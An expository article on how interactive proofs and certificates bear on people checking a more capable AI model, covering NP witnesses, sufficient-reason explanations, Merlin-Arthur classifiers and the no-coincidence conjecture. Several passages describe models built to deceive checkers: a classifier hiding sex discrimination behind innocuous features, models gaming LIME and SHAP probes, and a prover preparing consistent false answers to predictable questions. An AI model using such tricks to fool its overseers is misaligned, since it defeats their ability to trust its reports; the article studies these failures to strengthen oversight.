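# Explanations as Certificates: What Interactive Proofs Show About Checking a Stronger AI

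## What does it mean for a weak checker to certify a stronger system's answer?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem requires. Part of it deals with a weak but trusted machine, called the verifier, that must accept or reject the claims of a powerful but untrusted machine, called the prover. Since the 1980s, theorists have worked out in some detail which claims a verifier can safely accept, and under what conditions.

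A person who checks the work of a more capable AI model is in much the same position as the verifier. The person cannot redo the work and has no guarantee that the model is right, or even honest. But the person can ask for an explanation, question the model, or set a second model against it. Complexity theory has theorems about similar methods, though whether they carry over to people and AI models is a separate question.

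Explanations are puzzling even when honesty is not in question. Suppose the model computes its explanation E = f(X) entirely from data X that the checker already has, and let Y be anything the checker would like to know. Then H(Y | X, E) = H(Y | X), where H is Shannon's measure of remaining uncertainty, so the explanation adds no information. A reasoner with unlimited time could have worked it out from X and would learn nothing from reading it. Yet people often learn from such explanations, including the proofs in a geometry textbook, which all follow from the axioms at the front.

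An explanation can help reasoners with limited time by saving them computation. For example, the number 8051 itself fixes whether it is prime, so in Shannon's sense the answer adds no information, but a person still has to work it out. Trying each prime in turn with pencil and paper would take 23 divisions to reach 83, the first that divides 8051 evenly. Someone told that 8051 is 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. For numbers of a few thousand digits, a computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors.

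A checker could factor 8051 without any search by noticing that it equals 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). How much work an explanation saves therefore depends on the best method the checker could have used without it, and for most interesting problems nobody has proved what that method is.

### The vocabulary

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that a brake disc has worn below the minimum thickness stamped on it. The mechanic is the *prover*, the powerful, untrusted party that tries to convince; he knows far more about cars than the customer and earns money from repairs. The customer, who has ten minutes and a gauge, is the *verifier*, the limited, trusted party that accepts or rejects the claim. A verifier who is a person, or stands for one, is usually called a judge. To check the claim, the customer measures the disc and compares the result with the stamped minimum.

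*Completeness* guarantees that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. If a mechanic correctly tells a customer that her brake disc is too thin, he can hand her the disc and she can confirm it with a gauge. *Soundness* guarantees that a dishonest prover can get a false claim accepted only with small probability. Measuring the disc protects the customer from a mechanic who lies about its thickness, but not from one who hands her a worn disc from another car. If he can make that swap, her procedure is not sound, because soundness has to hold against every trick, including those the verifier has not thought of.

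Formally, an interactive proof must meet two conditions. If the claim is true, *some* prover must be able to make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3 (completeness). If the claim is false, *no* prover, however powerful, can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3 (soundness). The exact fractions are conventional, since repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict reduces both error probabilities exponentially. Both conditions are needed because a verifier could achieve soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or completeness alone by accepting every claim.

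A *transcript* is the step-by-step record of a computation or line of reasoning, like the mechanic's job sheet listing every test in order. An *oracle* is a black box that anyone can query without seeing inside, like the emissions tester that prints "pass" or "fail". Each query counts as one step of computation. In theories of AI oversight, the oracle stands in for human judgement or outside data, and some of the best-known proofs about verifiers fail when an oracle is present.

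### Classes of questions

"Limited" usually means that the machine runs in polynomial time, taking at most about n^k steps on a question of length n, for some fixed k. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by what it takes to answer them.

| Class | What it takes | A typical question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Polynomial time | Does this road map contain a route from one town to another under 100 km? |
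| NP | Polynomial time to check a "yes", given a short certificate | Does this social network contain 300 people who are all friends with each other? |
| coNP | The same for a "no" | Is the network free of any such group? |
| Polynomial hierarchy | A fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all" | Is there a delivery plan that works whichever roads close? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Can the first player force a win in a board game that ends within n² moves? |
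| EXP | Exponential time | Can White force a win in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the number of moves? |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a "yes", given an exponentially long certificate | A short rule describes a map with 2^n countries. Do three colours suffice? |

The example of the 300 friends comes from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who uses it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) to introduce the gap between finding an answer and checking one. A network of three billion users has more than 10^2000 groups of that size, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. The list of 300 names is a *certificate*, a short string that lets the verifier check a claim in far less time than it would need to settle the claim alone. Nobody knows of a comparably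 short certificate for the opposite claim, that no such group exists, so coNP has its own row.

The friends problem is also *NP-complete*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems are NP-complete too, including three-colouring a map and finding a setting of variables that makes a logical formula true.

### Proved and unproved separations

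Each class in the table lies inside the ones below it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. Theorists have proved that P ≠ EXP and that NP ≠ NEXP. The first proof is a diagonal argument. A machine with exponential time can take the description of any polynomial-time machine, simulate that machine on its own description, and output the opposite answer. It therefore disagrees with every polynomial-time machine on at least one input. So at least one of the inclusions between P and EXP is strict, but nobody has proved which. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that P ≠ NP, NP ≠ coNP, P ≠ PSPACE, PSPACE ≠ EXP and EXP ≠ NEXP, and that each further alternation in the polynomial hierarchy adds power.

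This was still the case in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled many open problems. The closest result came on November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply. The determinant of a matrix has small algebraic circuits, but the permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs, does not. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof gives no technique for separating P from NP or from PSPACE. Separating P from PSPACE ought to be easier, since P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PSPACE.

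These conjectures bear on whether a verifier needs a prover. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that if P = NP, one could in theory efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. A verifier could then produce its own certificates. If P = PSPACE, it could do the same for every problem in PSPACE. In either case, the classical protocols would be pointless, but they would still be complete and sound because those guarantees do not depend on the conjectures. The guarantees of protocols that use cryptography may.

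Even settling whether P equals NP would tell us little about how hard a particular question is in practice. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and that software could do well on the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, the NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time, but that leaves open how much more. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a much stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), about a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT has n switches and a list of rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each. The problem is to decide whether all the switches can be set so that every rule has at least one of its three switches in the position it names.

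Exhaustive search tries all 2^n settings of n switches. An algorithm from 1985, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, cuts that to roughly 1.618^n, so 100 switches take about 10^21 steps instead of 10^30. ETH is the claim that such improvements have a limit, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

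In late October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and then Anthropic proved the hypothesis false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives OpenAI's bound on the algorithm's running time, which is 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Because log log n / √log n tends to zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0.

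The fraction falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it equals 1 at n = 2^16 and reaches one half only at n = 2^256, about 10^77. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the version attaining the stated bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

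The result removes the premise of hundreds of earlier results of the form "if ETH is true, this problem needs at least so much time", though their conclusions may still be true. It does not come close to showing that P = NP. A polynomial n^k is 2^(k log n), so its exponent grows only like the logarithm of n, while the exponent in the new bound is almost n. The algorithm speeds up 3-SAT and its versions with longer rules, but not every NP-complete problem. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

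Suppose a standard (multitape) Turing machine can check a certificate for some claim in T steps. A machine without the certificate can try every possible certificate in 2^(O(T)) steps. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the new algorithm reduces this to 2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √log T)). This slightly lowers the upper bound on how many steps a certificate can save, at least for very large T.

Other conjectures fell along with ETH. Anthropic also found an O(n^1.9992) algorithm for deciding whether three of n given integers sum to zero, contradicting the conjecture that no algorithm improves on n² by any fixed power of n, and made a similar improvement for shortest paths in networks. Bill Gasarch responded in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow, by publishing his two-year-old notes on why people believed such conjectures.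 Beyond plain opinion, he had two reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people had failed to find a fast algorithm, and a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of NP. He had only the first reason for the conjectures that fell. Decades of failure by human researchers now look like rather weak evidence, so the case for P ≠ NP depends more on the second reason than it used to. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^c)) steps.

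Experts have not changed their views much on the main question, whether P equals NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. He thinks a proof might come at any time. Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime, from people or machines.

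### Certifying, persuading and giving understanding

People want different things from an explanation, and the number 8051 helps show the differences. The factorization 83 × 97 certifies that 8051 is composite. Anyone who can multiply can check the product and rely on it, regardless of who wrote it or why.

An explanation can persuade a reader without certifying its conclusion. One could argue that 8051 is prime because it is odd, its digits add up to 14, it does not end in 0 or 5, and none of the primes from 7 to 79 divides it. All of these statements are true, and a reader in a hurry may well be convinced. But the conclusion is false, because the argument leaves out the last two primes that need checking, 83 and 89, and 83 divides 8051.

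The remark that 8051 is 90² − 7² also certifies the factors, but it gives a reason for them and a method to try on other numbers as well, which is at least part of what people mean by understanding. The theorems about provers and verifiers concern certification, which is the subject of what follows.

The ETH case shows that a proof can be certified without being easy to understand. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that goes through a formal proof line by line. Lean is a fair example of a weak, trusted verifier because it could not have found the proofs, and its check does not depend on trusting whoever did. Yet Impagliazzo, whom OpenAI's outside expert Ryan Williams had recruited to help study the result, called the first version he received completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for China Science Daily. Simpler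 expositions by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali followed within days. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass made extensive use of ChatGPT to produce an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

A certificate also covers only the statement that the verifier checked. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people encoding a theorem wrongly, so that Lean verifies something other than what they intended. The ETH proofs had a mild form of this problem. Each company had formalized its algorithm on its own model of a computer, but not the step from that model to a standard one. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that outside researchers supplied that step in Lean between November 2 and 5. Popular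 AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that OpenAI's Lean proof also establishes a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, with (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

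## When does a one-shot explanation work as a certificate?

In the simplest arrangement, the prover writes one explanation and the verifier must decide from that text alone. The definition of NP describes this arrangement exactly and provides a test for any written justification.

### The definition of a witness

A type of claim is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checking procedure V and a polynomial p such that, for every claim x of that type:

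- If x is true, some string w, no longer than p(|x|), makes V(x, w) accept.
- If x is false, no string w makes V(x, w) accept.

Here |x| is the length of x, and w is the *witness*, another word for a certificate.

In a written justification, x is the claim, worded precisely enough to be true or false, and w is the explanation. V is a checking procedure that the reader chooses before seeing any explanation, because a prover allowed to choose it would pick one that accepts everything. The last condition requires V to reject every explanation offered for a false claim.

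A small case of 3-SAT, the problem with switches and rules, shows how this works. Take three switches, a, b and c. Write ∨ for "or", a for "a is on" and ¬a for "a is off", and consider seven rules:

(1) a ∨ b ∨ c; (2) a ∨ b ∨ ¬c; (3) a ∨ ¬b ∨ c; (4) a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c; (5) ¬a ∨ b ∨ c; (6) ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c; (7) ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c.

The claim is that some setting of a, b and c obeys all seven rules. The witness is "a on, b off, c on", and checking it takes seven steps, one for each rule. Having a on satisfies rules 1 to 4, having c on satisfies rule 5, and having b off satisfies rules 6 and 7. If a prover offers "all three on" instead, the check fails at rule 7.

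Adding rule 8, ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c, makes the claim false, because each rule excludes exactly one of the eight settings and this one excludes the only setting left. To convince a verifier that no setting works, the prover could list all eight settings, each next to the rule it breaks. With 100 switches, such a list would have about 10^30 lines.

A shorter way is to merge the rules in pairs. Rules 1 and 2 together imply a ∨ b, because c cannot be both on and off. Merging like this reduces the eight rules to four and then to two, a and ¬a, which contradict each other. This technique, called resolution, saves an enormous amount of work on some large formulas and very little on others. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. Stronger proof systems can prove this in polynomially many steps,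 but nobody knows whether any system has a short refutation for every unsatisfiable formula. If one does, then NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

### Flaws and the absence of flaws

The same asymmetry applies to checking software. If an AI model reports that a program crashes, it can name an input that causes the crash, and anyone can run the program on that input. A report that the program never crashes covers every input. Many individual programs have short correctness proofs, but nobody knows a form of short proof that exists for all correct programs. A verifier who gets one explanation can therefore confirm a report of a flaw more easily than a report that there are none, provided the verifier can recognise the flaw when it appears.

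Aaronson gives an example in his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*. Deciding whether some input makes a given neural network output 1 is NP-hard. But if such an input exists, it is its own witness, because anyone can run the network on it and check the output.

Some explanations make both kinds of claim at once. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal where a machine-learning system accepts or rejects papers. An editor tells a rejected author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Anyone with access to the system can check this by running it on the changed paper. If the editor adds that no smaller change would have worked, checking the claim means ruling out every smaller change, and for neural networks no known type of short certificate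 exists for every true claim of this kind.

### Explanations with no sound check

Most explanations that people get from AI systems lack a suitable V. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's unstable income as the reason. She can check whether her income is unstable, but she has no procedure that would reject the explanation if the real cause were her postcode. Experiments on human judges, discussed later, address how far people rely on such explanations anyway.

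A feature-importance chart gives each input feature a number, which makes it look more rigorous. Readers take the chart to show what drove the decision, but recomputing the numbers from the formula only certifies the arithmetic. Developers can exploit this gap, and *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reviews several such attacks. The popular charting methods LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial inputs that do not resemble real data, so a developer can build a model that discriminates on real applicants but not on the probes. A false explanation then passes the check, so the procedure is not sound.

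Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a network runs. They test a proposed algorithm by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of the same trained network pass even strict tests of this kind. Some attribute different algorithms to the network, while others place the same algorithm in different parts of it. Passing the test may show that an explanation fits the network's behaviour, but it does not certify that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

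### Features that suffice for a prediction

One common kind of explanation does make an exact claim. Another of the imaginary editors tells the author that the system rejected the paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and would have rejected it whatever else it contained. Barceló and colleagues study such explanations, called *sufficient reasons*. Let M be a model that maps n yes-or-no features to a yes or a no, and let x be an input. A set of features is a sufficient reason for M(x) if every input that agrees with x on those features gets the same output as x.

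The difficulty of checking a sufficient reason depends on the model. In a decision tree, the checker follows the matching branch at each node that tests a fixed feature and both branches at each node that tests a free one. The reason holds if every leaf reached this way has the same label. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The checker sets each free feature to the value that moves the total furthest toward the opposite verdict, then computes the total once to see whether the verdict changes.

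Neither shortcut works for a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network with layers of units between input and output. Such a network can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not", and one that adds up k inputs, subtracts k − 1 and replaces negative results with zero acts as "and". The eight rules above can therefore become a network that outputs 1 exactly when the three switches obey them all. The explanation "none of the features matters, this network always outputs 0" is true for the network with eight rules but false for the network with seven. Anyone who could quickly check such explanations for every network could also quickly recognise every unsatisfiable formula.

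Barceló and colleagues compare how hard it is to check a sufficient reason with how hard it is to decide whether a short one exists. Their decision diagrams generalise decision trees.

| Task | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check that given features suffice | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether some k features suffice | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

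A perceptron's user doesn't need a prover, because she can find the shortest reason herself. With a decision diagram, finding such a reason is hard but checking it is easy, so an untrusted prover can help her. With a neural network, checking an explanation is coNP-complete, so even a correct explanation would need a second one to certify it.

Checking an explanation is still hard when it covers the whole model instead of one prediction. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), checking that a set of features suffices across all inputs is coNP-hard even for perceptrons.

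All of these are worst-case results, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and the networks people actually train may be easier. A user can also settle for a weaker claim by fixing the features, filling in the rest at random 500 times and checking whether the output ever changes. If more than 1% of random fillings change the output, she has a more than 99.3% chance of seeing it happen. But she would probably miss a change that occurs once in a billion fillings, and random fillings can be as unrealistic as the probes that LIME uses.

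### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid artificial inputs by working with real data and asking for a guarantee that one can measure on a test set. They start with two networks, Merlin and Arthur. Merlin sees a whole image and passes a small part of it to Arthur, which names the class from that part alone. If Arthur is usually right, it seems the parts Merlin selects must be informative.

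The part of an image that Merlin passes to Arthur may not be evidence for the class Arthur chooses. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and sea and sky appear equally often with both. Training the two networks together can produce a code in which Merlin passes on a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur then classifies every image correctly, even though a patch of sea is no evidence of a boat.

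A third network, Morgana, stops this code from working. It also selects part of each image, but it is trained to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which network sent the part, and can answer "Don't know!". While the code is in use, Morgana can send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Further training teaches Arthur to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then succeed only by selecting something that distinguishes the classes, such as the boat.

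The guarantee uses two error rates. In each class, Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selection in at most a fraction ε_c of cases (completeness), and names the wrong class from Morgana's in at most a fraction ε_s (soundness). The theorem concerns the *precision* of a feature that Merlin selects, which is the share of all images containing that feature that belong to the same class as the original. On average,

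precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − r / (1 − ε_c + r/B), where r = κε_s/α.

B measures how unequal the classes are in size, and equals 1 if they are the same size. The main assumptions concern the other two quantities. The *relative success rate* α compares how often Morgana and Merlin convince Arthur when a suitable feature is present. Morgana does not have to play perfectly, but the guarantee weakens if Morgana is much worse than Merlin at finding features.

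The *asymmetric feature correlation* κ measures a quirk of the data, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with 14 images for which κ is 6. In one class, six images show a single fish each and a seventh shows six fruits. In the other, six images show a single fruit each and a seventh shows all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so it has a precision of only 1/2. Merlin can still indicate the first class with a fish and the second with a fruit, and Morgana can exploit this only on the two images with six objects.

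Suppose the classes are equal in size, Merlin fails 5% of the time and Morgana succeeds 2% of the time. The average precision is then at least 0.93 if κ/α is 1, but the bound drops to 0.78 if κ/α is 10 and to 0.27, which is below chance, if it is 100. Nobody can currently confirm that a realistic dataset has a small κ, so Wäldchen and colleagues assume it. In their tests on handwritten digits, the bound never exceeded the measured precision, though it was loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels. The guarantee also covers only the average precision. An average of 0.93 ensures that at least 65% of the selected features have a precision above 0.8, but it doesn't identify which ones.

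They also tried to make the system deceive. They took census data, removed marital status and relationship because both correlate strongly with sex, and trained a classifier to accept only men. Merlin could send only one feature per person and was penalised for revealing the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin hid the discrimination by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin revealed the sex despite the same penalty. A heavier penalty did make Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated effectively. When they left marital status and relationship in the data, Merlin could use them as a substitute for sex.

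A company could use such a classifier for hiring, and an auditor could test it with her own Morgana. An applicant would still receive a single feature as the explanation, but that feature would work as a certificate only because of the adversarial testing. The auditor's Morgana would have to be about as capable as the company's Merlin.

### Computer-checked proofs

Computer-checked proofs fit the definition of a witness much better, and AI systems produced many of them in 2026. The best-known concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof was released as about 17 million lines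 of Lean source code, with a four-page note but no paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a statement quoted in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026).

Here x is the hypothesis as a formal statement in Lean, w is the code, and V is Lean's proof checker. Mathematicians agreed on the checker long before the proof existed. They have to trust it, since a bug could let a false proof through. They also need a computer to run it. The code's 17 million lines are short enough for a machine to check, but a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read them.

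Gasarch's worry that people may encode a theorem wrongly applies here too, and Popular AI adds that someone must check the axioms and imported code a proof relies on. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is manageable, since Mathlib's definition is only a few lines long. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, then s has real part 1/2, unless s is one of the "trivial" zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) or s = 1. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib had to assign one. A reviewer has to notice details like this, but in a few lines instead of 17 million. The reviewer must also check the definitions those lines use, such as that of ζ.

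People also have to work out why the proof succeeds. On November 25, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers, but Alpöge has described how he and Claude found it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler setting and then steered the search towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument.

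The refutation of ETH raised the same problem at first. Williams, OpenAI's outside expert, said that two or three parts of the company's proof looked alien and needed work from the whole community, as Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу*. According to 许, a working group planned to write a fully readable proof, hold an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and meet in person in 2027.

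### The no-coincidence conjecture

Lean can check a claim about a neural network if someone can state it formally and prove it, but proving it may be harder than stating it. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes facts that seem to hold only because nothing prevents them. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π because they see no reason why any digit should be favoured, but nobody has proved it. Many facts about a network's behaviour may be like this, so ARC looks for explanations that are weaker than proofs but that a machine can still check.

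The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that such explanations exist because of a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman, turns this principle into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits. The logic gates in these circuits never send two different inputs to the same output, so one can run the whole circuit backwards.

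Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Say that C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. A circuit that behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs would have property P only by an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that does too, so one expects about 2^n such cases. The probability of none is about e^(−2^n), which is roughly 10^(−445) for n = 10.

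Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that there is always some reason, and that one can write it down briefly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that:

- For every circuit C with property P, some string π of polynomial length makes V(C, π) accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

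The completeness condition is the same as for a witness, but the soundness condition is much weaker. V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. By the same kind of estimate, such a circuit has about a 1/e chance (37%) of having property P. V must accept every such circuit that has P, and the only structure it can use is that the first n bits stay the same, so it will presumably also accept many that lack P. An accepted π is therefore evidence that the property would be no great coincidence, but it does not prove that the property holds, and it offers little protection from a prover who can choose the circuit.

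Full soundness, where V rejects every circuit without property P, would be too much to expect, because it would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. This is because deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. Given any circuit D with a one-bit output, we can build a reversible circuit that maps (x, y, z) to itself if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if D never outputs 1.

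ARC cares about this because a trained network is surprising in a similar way: it does far better on its training data than a network with random weights would. ARC wants to explain such behaviour completely and use the explanations to estimate the risk of rare failures, or to detect when a network produces a good output for an unusual reason. It does not need people to understand the explanations. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose confidence that networks can be explained in this sense and change direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists proving the conjecture as an open problem, but Neyman thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so it could not be proved from them.

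Aaronson likes the question but doubts the conjecture. He discusses a version that he attributes to Paul Christiano, formerly of ARC, about neural networks that turn 2n bits into n real numbers. The task is to distinguish a network with random weights from one that gives at least one positive number for every input. An input for which all the numbers are negative is a witness that a network doesn't always give a positive number. Christiano conjectures that a network that always does also has a witness, which would show with, say, 99% confidence that the network is not just a random one. Aaronson suspects that a network with such an unlikely property may by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

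He and John Dunbar have not settled the matter, but in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) they work out which random networks it makes sense to ask about. Some random networks give nearly the same output for every input, so the property is either unsurprising or trivial to rule out. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated if and only if the function each unit applies averages to zero over a normal distribution. The common choice max(0, x) does not meet this condition, but it does after subtracting a suitable constant.

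Cryptography gives some support to Aaronson's doubt. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was rewritten. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that if someone obfuscated a network's weights this way, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. This would not refute the conjecture, which requires only that an explanation exist, even if nobody can find it. Whoever obfuscated the network could give a verifier the original network and the random choices used, and the verifier could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. ARC similarly plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms, instead of searching for it afterwards. By its own account,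 ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

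## What does questioning a prover add to a written explanation?

Proving a theorem in class is easier than proving it in a textbook, because a textbook's author must answer every objection in advance. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) used this comparison to introduce interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. NP covers proofs that can be written down in a book, and they wanted a definition that also covered proofs explained in class. Their verifier tosses coins to choose its questions, because without this randomness the questions would add nothing to a written proof.

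### Predictable questions

Suppose each question a tax inspector asks depends only on the tax return and the answers so far. Arora and Barak (2007) prove in their textbook *Computational Complexity* that a polynomial-time verifier of this kind can check exactly the claims in NP.

The witness is the transcript of a successful interview. A reader can check it by running the inspector's procedure and confirming that it produces the same questions after the same answers and accepts at the end. An honest taxpayer's answers produce such a transcript if the claim is true, but none exists for a false claim, because a dishonest taxpayer could otherwise recite its answers and pass. The inspector could therefore have asked for the whole transcript in writing instead of holding the interview.

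To check claims beyond NP, the verifier has to choose its questions at random and tolerate a small risk of error. If it must never accept a false claim, any accepting transcript, including the coin tosses, is still an NP witness.

### Random questions

Arora and Barak give the example of Marla, who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur asks her to turn around, tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in the left cup, and has her name the drinks. They repeat this 50 times. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of getting every answer right is 2^(−50), less than one in 10^15. If Arthur alternated the cups instead of tossing a coin, she could pass without tasting anything.

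The same trick works on the mathematical claim that two networks of the same size really differ, rather than being one network with the names changed. If they are the same, a list matching the names in one to the names in the other is a witness. Arora and Barak note that the claim that they differ is not known to be in NP. But a verifier can test it by picking one of the networks at random, shuffling the names and asking the prover which one it shuffled. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover is right half the time. The probability that a lying prover answers correctly in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

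This protocol fails if the prover sees the coin. In 1985, László Babai independently proposed a similar kind of proof in which the prover sees every toss once it has happened. He called his verifier Arthur and his prover Merlin, names that Wäldchen and colleagues later borrowed for their classifiers. A year after Babai's proposal, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any protocol with secret coins has a counterpart with public coins and at most two more messages, although Goldwasser and her colleagues had expected secret coins to be more powerful. So the verifier does not, in general, need to hide its coins, as long as the prover has to commit to each answer before the next toss.

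Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, or even know who it is, as long as it trusts that its own coin tosses are random. But Babai and Moran (1988) observe that the verifier must toss the coins itself, so a third party who reads the transcript afterwards has less reason to be convinced. For example, Marla and Arthur could have staged all 50 rounds. The log of an interview with an AI model has the same weakness, because a reader who doubts that the questioner chose the questions at random can't rely on it.

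Someone who questions an AI model therefore needs questions that the model cannot foresee. If the questions come from a published list, the model can prepare a consistent set of false answers, and questioning it adds nothing to a written explanation. A capable model may also be good at guessing what a person will improvise, so it is safer to choose questions at random.

The number of questions matters too. Babai showed that any protocol with a fixed number of rounds can be reduced to two rounds. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos then showed that if such protocols existed for every problem in coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which theorists doubt. A handful of follow-up questions is therefore probably not enough to check claims that something does not exist.

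### The sum-check protocol

In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a protocol in which the number of questions grows with the size of the claim. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) describe the protocol's core method, which lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over exponentially many inputs with about one question per variable.

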